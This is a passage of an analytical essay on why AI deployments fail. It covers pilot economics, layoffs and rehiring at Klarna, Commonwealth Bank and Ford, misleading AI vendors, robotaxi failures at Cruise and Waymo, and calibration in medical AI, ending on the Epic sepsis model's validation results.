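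Poor integration can begin long before anyone installs the software. Researchers spent 2019 to 2023 with software developers at a multinational fashion company, following its AI projects. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* reports that they traced the trouble to the first dealings between developers and other employees. A system can perform well in a demonstration and still be useless to a buyer or shop manager if nobody asked them how they work.

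None of these surveys divides the money lost by cause, so there is no good estimate of how much organisations lose because AI cannot do a task. The labels are also unreliable. "Poor data" may mean that someone could clean up the records in a month, or that no available record contains the answer, as with the yearly incomes in Robodebt. In the second case, a company that pays for better data management will lose that money too.

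### Failed pilots as cheap experiments

A common reply to the failure figures is that companies run pilots to find out what works, so they should expect many to fail. A pilot is worth its cost if

q × B > K

where q is the chance of success, B is the value of a success after all later costs, and K is the cost of the pilot. If a pilot costs $200,000 and one in four succeeds, as in the NANDA data, a success has to be worth more than $800,000. The best cases that Challapally and colleagues describe saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside suppliers. A company with prospects like these should run pilots even though it expects three-quarters of them to fail. If only one in 20 succeeds, each success has to be worth more than $4 million, and far fewer ideas are worth trying.

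This is a good argument for small pilots that end on time, as Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check did. MD Anderson's project also began as a fairly modest commitment, but after 12 extensions IBM's fees were 16 times the original sum. Zillow had handled thousands of homes before it learned how badly it could misjudge prices in an unusual market. An organisation can limit the cost of failure by setting the budget, the required standard and the end date before it starts.

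Pilots also take up skilled employees' time, which rarely appears in the budget, and a bad pilot can make staff reluctant to try the next one. S&P Global found that companies with high failure rates met more resistance from customers and employees, although the resistance may have caused some of the failures. An organisation learns little from a pilot that it could have ruled out by checking whether the data contain the answer.

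### Gains that arrive late

Another reply is that new technology often takes years to pay off, because companies first have to retrain people and reorganise work. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In US Census Bureau data, manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, while early adopters tended to grow faster later. The data end in 2021, before generative AI was in wide use, and the companies that survived long enough to show later gains may have been stronger from the start.

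The 2026 surveys fit this account but do not confirm it. McKinsey's flat 37% could mean that profits lag behind adoption, or that much of the new adoption is not worthwhile. To tell which, a company can check whether more of a system's output meets the required standard, or whether people spend less time checking and repairing it. If the system is going to pay off, at least one of these should improve before profits do. A company that sees neither improvement after a year has little reason to expect a later return from the same system.

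Some failed projects may work with better models. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so quickly that a company that gave up on similar work in 2024 should probably try it again. Waiting for a better model often costs little, because a company can stop the project and keep the test cases. Zillow could not wait cheaply because it owned thousands of homes and had to sell them for whatever buyers would pay.

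## Why buyers expect more than systems can do

Companies that lose money on AI often had a sensible-looking reason to buy it. They compared the tasks a system could do with the tasks they paid employees to do, and the two lists largely matched. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The system can do most of the tasks in the job description.
2. The tasks in the job description are the job.
3. The system can therefore replace the person who does the job.

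### From tasks to jobs

Often a system can do most of the listed tasks, but a count of tasks doesn't show how long each one takes. Suppose a service team gets 200 simple enquiries a day, which take five minutes each, and 100 complicated ones, which take 20 minutes each. A system that handles every simple enquiry deals with two-thirds of the enquiries but only a third of the work. If the company then cuts two-thirds of the team, the remaining staff will have time for only half of the complicated enquiries.

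Job descriptions also leave out much of what people do at work. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), management professor Nita Chhinzer estimates that half of job performance consists of spotting problems, taking initiative, working with a team and similar behaviour. Job descriptions, which are often out of date, usually list only the required tasks. In an Associated Press article for laid-off workers whose old employer wants them back, Bussewitz (2026) quotes several experts who make similar points, and adds that many companies have never properly documented procedures such as bookkeeping. Without a full written account of a job, a company cannot check whether a system does all of it.

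Even when a job description is complete, a system that can do most of the job cannot replace the person who does it, because someone still has to do the rest and answer for the result. For example, a customer whose card stops working abroad may need an employee with the authority to make an exception, and that employee may later have to explain the decision to a manager.

The company may still need fewer people. Suppose ten employees work 40 hours a week each, and a system takes over 240 of their 400 hours. The remaining 160 hours would keep four people busy. But if checking the system's output and taking over its difficult cases adds 60 hours, the company needs five or six. That can save a lot of money, provided the company doesn't cut the team to four.

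SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, found a similar gap between tasks and jobs in a 2026 study that drew on a survey of 14,245 workers. The average share of tasks that were automated rose over the year, but the share of jobs at high risk of displacement fell from 6% to 5.1%.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer service agent in 2024, laid off workers and paused hiring, according to Customer Experience Dive. The agent handled simple questions well, but customers complained that its answers to complicated ones were generic, and some of the staff who knew the company well were gone. Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality".

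Klarna then began to recruit people for customer service but kept its AI agent. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through outside companies.

By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna said its AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, but Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user had fallen by about 10%. The company also says customers are as satisfied with the AI agent as with a person. This is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's remark about quality, although a good average across mostly simple questions could hide bad service on the difficult ones.

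Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a cruder mistake. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs and planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot for customer calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff reported rising workloads, and the union took the case to a workplace tribunal, as Digital Watch reports in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

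The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was too small to justify the cuts. If 45 people each work 38 hours a week, that many calls would keep them busy only if each took about 51 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or had other reasons to think it needed fewer staff.

In August the bank admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from employees, Information Age reports. Staff without a union might have found it much harder to challenge the bank's figures.

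Charles Poon, a vice-president at Ford, said in June 2026 that the company had mistakenly thought AI and adjusted design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before it could build their knowledge into its automated systems, according to *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024.

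Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that Ford recruited 350 veteran engineers over three years. They run weekly design reviews, train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that do not work well. Ford also kept the AI that did work, including a system that uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check hoses and electrical connections. In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power. Ford changed its staffing, reviews and tools over the same period, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

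Some of the 350 engineers came from suppliers, and Bussewitz reports that Ford "hired or promoted" them, so some already worked there. Headlines often describe them as people whom Ford had replaced with AI and then rehired, but the number does not measure how many jobs Ford had tried and failed to automate.

### What the rehiring surveys measured

Several companies have tried to find out how common such reversals are.

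| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US human resources managers | Employers that rehired after AI-driven layoffs | 32% |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human resources leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | Employers that had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs they cut because of AI | 68% |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI | Employers that had to reinstate "the same or similar roles" | 32% |
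| SHL, June and July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and the UK | Workers who said AI had replaced them and the same employer had asked them back | 16% |

TechIntelPro reports the Orgvue survey, and the Careerminds result comes from Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. The Robert Half figure is in an article by Joshua Hong (2026), *‘AI rebounding’*. Robert Half also surveyed 1,365 hiring managers in Canada and found that 34% of the employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had reinstated them or very similar ones, according to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*

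In SHL's survey results, published in October, 19.1% of all American workers surveyed said that AI had replaced them and that they had since been asked back. In the UK the figure was 13%. The headline of Joshua Hong's article wrongly presents the US figure, rounded to "nearly 20%", as a share of only those workers whom AI had replaced.

The American figure is too high to believe. SHRM equates 5.1% of US employment with 7.9 million jobs, so total employment is about 155 million, and 19.1% of that is about 30 million people. Yet from the start of 2025 to October 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only about 176,000 announced US job cuts that employers attributed to AI. Employers do not announce every cut or always give the real reason, but they can hardly have concealed more than 99% of the cuts. Some respondents probably took "replaced" to include losing part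 of their work, and others may have answered carelessly.

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) points out that workers know only what their employer told them about why their job ended. SHL also asked about invitations to return, which do not always lead to a rehire. A self-reported online survey can show what workers believe happened and what they would want before going back, but not whether an employer cut a job because of AI or whether the AI then failed to do it.

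Employers should know more about their own decisions, but their answers also have to be interpreted carefully. In a Robert Half survey, hiring managers could give several reasons for reinstating jobs. About 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than they had expected. But 39% cited increased business demand, which can lead a company to hire again even if its AI works perfectly.

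Few laid-off workers seem to return to their old employers. Visier, which makes workforce software, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that employers had rehired 5.3% of the people they laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). That figure covers layoffs for any reason. It is compatible with Robert Half's 32%, because Robert Half counts an employer as having reversed course even if it cuts 100 jobs and restores one.

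The Careerminds figures are harder to reconcile with it. About a third of employers said they had refilled between 25% and 50% of the jobs, and slightly more said they had refilled over half. If the employers had all cut similar numbers of jobs, they would have refilled at least 26% overall. Both findings could still be true if most of the jobs went to new people, or if employers reverse AI layoffs much more often than other layoffs. Careerminds sells workforce-planning software, Robert Half is a recruitment firm and SHL sells tests of employees' abilities, so all three gain if employers worry about having cut the wrong jobs.

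Tilo (2026) reports in *AI rebounding will cost more* that Gartner expects employers to need to rehire 30% of the people they lay off because of AI. Nobody can check this forecast yet.

### Demonstrations, competitors and forecasts

Buyers often first see a product in a demonstration where the seller chooses what to show. A system that completes a task 60% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a seller who can rehearse or record the demonstration will almost always have a success to present. The seller can also pick a customer with a simple problem and complete records. Buyers can judge the system better if they bring their own cases, including some that their staff found difficult, and watch every attempt.

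Chhinzer says that vendors promised production increases of 20% to 30% without allowing for the people needed to check the work. A manager may accept such a promise because competitors seem to be achieving it. Companies announce AI-related job cuts, partly because shareholders may welcome them, but tend to reverse them quietly. Other managers therefore hear about more apparent successes than failures.

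According to SmarterArticles, a Gartner analyst said that more than half of the firm's large corporate clients had been given a savings target to meet through AI. A manager with such a target has to find jobs to cut whether or not the system can do them. Investors may also have influenced Klarna. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, noted that Klarna's rush towards AI roughly coincided with its preparations to sell shares to the public.

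Companies have also cut jobs because they expected AI to become good enough soon. Chhinzer thinks this may be one of the first times that employers have cut jobs before the savings meant to justify the cuts existed. Meta, for instance, laid off 10% of its workforce in May 2026. It had explored much deeper cuts in its internal plans, based on a vision of AI taking over much of its employees' daily work, but did not make them.

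Such forecasts can be reasonable, since the best score on the simulated bank's tasks doubled in nine months, but the timing matters. Suppose an employee costs $5,000 a month and the company loses $8,000 a month if nobody does the work properly. If the company dismisses the employee a year before the system is ready, it loses $36,000 even after saving the wages. If it waits a year too long, it wastes $60,000 in wages. But a company that tests each new model on its own cases can learn within weeks that the system is ready, so it wastes only a few thousand dollars by waiting.

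Cutting staff too early can also be hard to undo. SHL found that among workers who had been asked back, 51% would want a substantial pay rise, 42% would want a written guarantee of job security, and 8% would refuse to return on any terms.

Some companies that blame AI for layoffs did not believe that AI could do the work. According to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*, Forrester says some companies attribute cuts to future AI when their real motive is financial. If such a company later rehires, it may simply have cut too many people.

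### False claims by sellers

Some buyers expect too much because sellers mislead them. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to check it. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It may no longer claim that the service performs as well as a lawyer unless it has evidence.

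The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, fined two investment advisers in March 2024. Delphia paid $225,000 for claiming to use clients' personal data in its investment models when it had not built the means to do so. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

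Later cases involve larger sums and bolder claims. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors and told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and Romania placed the orders by hand. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its conversational software could replace human sales staff. The agency alleges that some of these businesses lost as much as $250,000.

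In another 2025 FTC case, Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, testing showed that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC ordered the company to have evidence for future claims but did not fine it.

These cases were mostly about statements of what a product already did or how well the seller had tested it. A seller who predicts a 30% gain in productivity next year is much harder to prosecute, even if the prediction is badly wrong. So buyers should ask for a test that compares the system with people who do the same job, which DoNotPay lacked.

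### Automation that lasted

The reversals get more attention than the automation that worked. In Robert Half's US survey, two-thirds of the employers that had cut jobs because of AI had not reinstated any of them, although some may do so later. Of the employers Careerminds surveyed, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the jobs without operational problems, 66.1% said it had replaced some of them successfully, and only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

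Klarna also kept using its AI agent after it began to recruit people again. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the agent handled two-thirds of customer enquiries, and that since its launch response times had improved by 82% and repeat problems had fallen by 25%. These are Klarna's own figures, and simple questions may account for much of the gain. But even Leggett, who thinks Klarna went too far, expects AI to take over simple enquiries completely and to erode jobs.

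Lasting automation does not always reduce staff. In October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that only 20% had cut staff because of AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). Most seem to have used AI to help their employees or to serve more customers with the same number of staff.

When jobs do come back, they may not go to the people who lost them. Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret laying people off because of AI, but that the jobs return abroad or at significantly lower pay, according to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. An employer may still need a person but, with AI doing part of the work, be able to hire someone less experienced. It may also be using the AI's failure as a chance to cut wages. In either case the company could benefit, while the worker it dismissed has lost a job that the AI could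 not fully do.

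## Driving systems outside the conditions they were built for

A driving system that meets something it cannot handle may injure somebody within seconds, whereas a company whose AI customer service agent cannot handle its calls can usually hire people again. The car industry has therefore had to define operating conditions more carefully than most industries, and US regulators publish much of what happens when a system fails in those conditions.

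### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain, a term from the industry standard SAE J3016, is the set of specific conditions under which the system is meant to function (ANSI, the American standards body, 2018). These can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars that do all the driving with nobody ready to take over, but only inside such a domain. Part of the domain is an area on a map, like the map of Northern California that the state regulator CPUC publishes.

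Distribution shift can happen inside the domain as well as outside it. A system's overall error rate is an average across situations:

overall error rate = sum of (share of driving in each situation × error rate in that situation)

Suppose a car makes a serious error once in 10 million ordinary miles, but once in every 1,000 miles of roadworks. If roadworks make up one mile in 100,000, it makes a serious error about once in 9 million miles. If a new route raises that share to one mile in 1,000, the car makes about ten times as many serious errors per mile with the same software. Engineers can calculate this if they know both error rates, but they have no error rate for a situation that never appeared in training or testing.

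A car ends up outside the conditions its makers tested when people use its driving system where the designers did not mean it to work, or when something happens on an approved road that nobody had tested.

### Autopilot on an ordinary road

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose occupants were standing beside it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 20, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. *Tesla partly liable in Florida Autopilot trial, jury awards $329M in damages* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that neither McGee nor Autopilot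 braked in time.

Tesla blamed the driver alone, saying he was speeding, distracted and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. The victims' side replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions of this kind, and had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere, according to *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*. Tesla's account of the driver's actions and the victims' account of Tesla's design choices can both be true.

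In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed a third of the compensation and all of the punitive damages, about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant in this trial, so he did not have to pay his share under the verdict, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla said it would appeal.

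The verdict is weak evidence about how well Autopilot drives, because pressing the accelerator might have overridden a better system too. There is a stronger case for limiting where Autopilot can be used. If it had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have known that he was the one steering.

Tesla's newer assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also needs a driver's supervision. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths identified in federal filings. A system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it, and redactions in the filings make the cause harder for outsiders to judge.

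### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

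| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.7 before | The software predicts that the woman will clear the robotaxi's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 before | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan point to a possible collision, but the software does not check for one |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 before | The robotaxi's software loses track of her |
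| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
| 0.25 before | The software detects an obstacle and sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 after | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
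| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software misjudged the impact partly because it relied on objects' last tracked positions, and the woman was too close for the car's laser sensors to detect most of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, but with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still.

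Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. No one was on board to stop it, though an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in 2018 even with a safety driver on board. The car eventually stopped because the legs of the woman it was dragging made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a driving problem. She survived, but the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped.

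Exponent, the engineering firm that examined the crash, found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. The car had followed its design in a situation the design did not cover. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have known an impact had occurred and checked before driving on. An error about the car's own location also contributed, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

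Cruise's lawyers stressed that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first, and some of the company's staff called such a scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman accepts the point about the Nissan but argues that a robotaxi has to cope with other people's mistakes. He is right, and the early warning signs were ordinary. A person was standing in a traffic lane with a car coming towards her, and many drivers would have slowed down.

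California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV said the company had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably only one of the reasons.

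### Waymo and the school buses

School buses are common and easy to see, and drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the US, must stop when one flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. The company explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new release then changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars waiting for a school bus now calculated that they were blocking it and moved off.

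One part of the software had started sending different predictions to another, even though nothing on the road had changed. This amounts to a distribution shift inside the system. Updating one part of a system can therefore remove an ability the company had already tested.

By 17 November Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, but the Austin school district reported five more illegal passes that month. The district had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

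A school bus incident in Austin shows how hard such failures are to attribute. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The software had stopped correctly, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, also reports that five human drivers passed the bus.

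### Closed lanes

Roadworks have caused Waymo trouble because the lanes change from day to day. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, updated the software and resumed them on 25 June.

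The problem returned between 1 October and 9 November, with 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Shortly afterwards, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. From 11 November, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. By the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

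Waymo issued another recall on the same day, after one of its cars was following a police officer's directions and had a collision when something briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the update for this problem was complete by 6 November. As in the Cruise crash, the car had trouble after losing sight of someone who was still there.

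### Comparisons with human drivers

The fleet that had these failures crashes much less often than human drivers do. The most useful comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Waymo's own published comparison covers more miles.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | To June 2026 |
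| Driverless miles | About 50 million | More than 270 million |
| Crashes of a kind people would normally report to the police | 68% fewer | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | – | 95% fewer |

The two sets of results are not independent, because they cover some of the same driving and depend on crash reports from Waymo. But an outside organization using its own method reached nearly the same figure for injuries.

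Carrier Management (2026) reports that the IIHS result rests on 64 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. With so few crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance alone. The researchers also had to judge which Waymo crashes a person would have reported to the police. If the correct count were twice as high, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate, but its 35% advantage in San Francisco would disappear. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weak result there.

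Waymo's figure for serious injuries comes from even fewer events. The company counts 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, which implies about 58 expected and three that happened. That is still a large difference, but the numbers for a single city are too small to show much. Waymo would expect an average driver to have about 1.2 such crashes over the first 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta, which means a 30% chance of having none.

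The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so these figures do not show that the cars drive better than a careful person. They also provide little evidence about freeways, because the IIHS data end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, and the human benchmarks Waymo has used are for surface streets.

Tesla's record is much harder to assess, because a crash count without the miles driven cannot show whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Its Cybercab robotaxi had eight crashes in the first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened on driverless trips at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened in trials at higher speeds with a test driver.

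Tesla says drivers who use FSD have far fewer major collisions, but that result reflects a person and a system working together. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, argues that crashes are increasing faster than miles driven. It also reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles within a year. City streets are harder to drive on than highways, so the crash rate could rise even if the software had not become worse.

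### Safer on average, wrong in the same way

Suppose human drivers would have 400 crashes over some distance. A driverless fleet avoids 300 of them, mostly crashes caused by drinking or phone use, but adds ten that no attentive person would cause. The total falls to 110, a 72.5% reduction, but the people in the ten new crashes still have good reason to complain. They may also be different people from those who benefit. For example, a road worker standing behind cones gains little from a reduction in rear-end collisions.

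Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. Neither the school-bus cases in Waymo's recall nor the closed-lane incidents in the November recall involved a collision, so crash statistics would not include them.

California's freeway ban on driverless cars responded to repeated failures in one setting and left the cars on the streets where the evidence for them is strongest. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by a viral video, Smart Cities Dive reports. That is a good reason not to ban them altogether, but a poor objection to a ban limited to freeways.

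Seven cars made the same error on one day in May because they all ran the same software. Like the benefit systems in Australia and Michigan, a driverless fleet repeats a mistake wherever the same conditions occur, until the company changes the software or keeps the cars away from those conditions. But a correction can also reach every car. Waymo updated its fleet for school buses in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers, though the later incidents show that the update did not fully fix the problem.

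Keeping driverless cars away from flooded roads is faster than fixing how they respond to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. That same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But such a restriction works only if someone can predict where the water will be. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further trouble with flooded roads, SFist (2026) reports.

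Driverless cars that rely on the same remote staff can also get stuck together if too many need help at the same time. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came in that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

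## Confident errors in medicine and public information

A driverless car that cannot interpret a dark traffic light can stop and ask its remote staff for help, but a chatbot usually answers even when it cannot do so reliably, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. If it tells a voter to register by 19 October when the deadline is 5 October, the voter can discover the mistake only by looking up the date, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. An AI tool that writes up a doctor's consultation can likewise produce a fluent note that includes a dose nobody mentioned.

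### When a system should decline to answer

Such errors do less damage if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If such a system gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 950 will be right. Abstention means declining to answer or act and passing the case to someone else, such as a doctor or an election office.

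In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should leave one to a person. Chow's rule applies to any system that can pass a case on. The system should answer only if

p × E < D

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, E is the cost of an error and D is the cost of passing the case on. If passing a case on costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, the system should answer only when the chance of error is under 2%.

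The rule depends on a good estimate of p. If a system estimates a 1% chance of error in 1,000 cases where the true chance is 5%, it answers them all at an expected cost of $10,000. The errors actually cost about $50,000, which is $30,000 more than passing every case on would have cost. If the system instead estimates 5% when the true chance is 1%, it spends $20,000 passing on cases that would have cost about $10,000 to answer. At these prices, overconfidence can waste up to $980 a case, compared with at most $20 for underconfidence.

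The person who takes over can also be wrong. If that person errs in 1% of cases, passing a case on costs $30 once those errors are counted, so the system should answer whenever its own chance of error is under 3%.

A well-calibrated system is useful only if it also gives higher risk scores to the patients who will become ill. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, a program that gave every patient a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would help no one.

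### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

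| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and choosing the same number of stays at random would have caught 18% of cases. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the cases the model caught, clinicians had already given antibiotics in time. It flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 alerts. When there was no alert, staff could not tell from its absence whether the patient was well or the model had missed the sepsis.

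Epic had reported much better results. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

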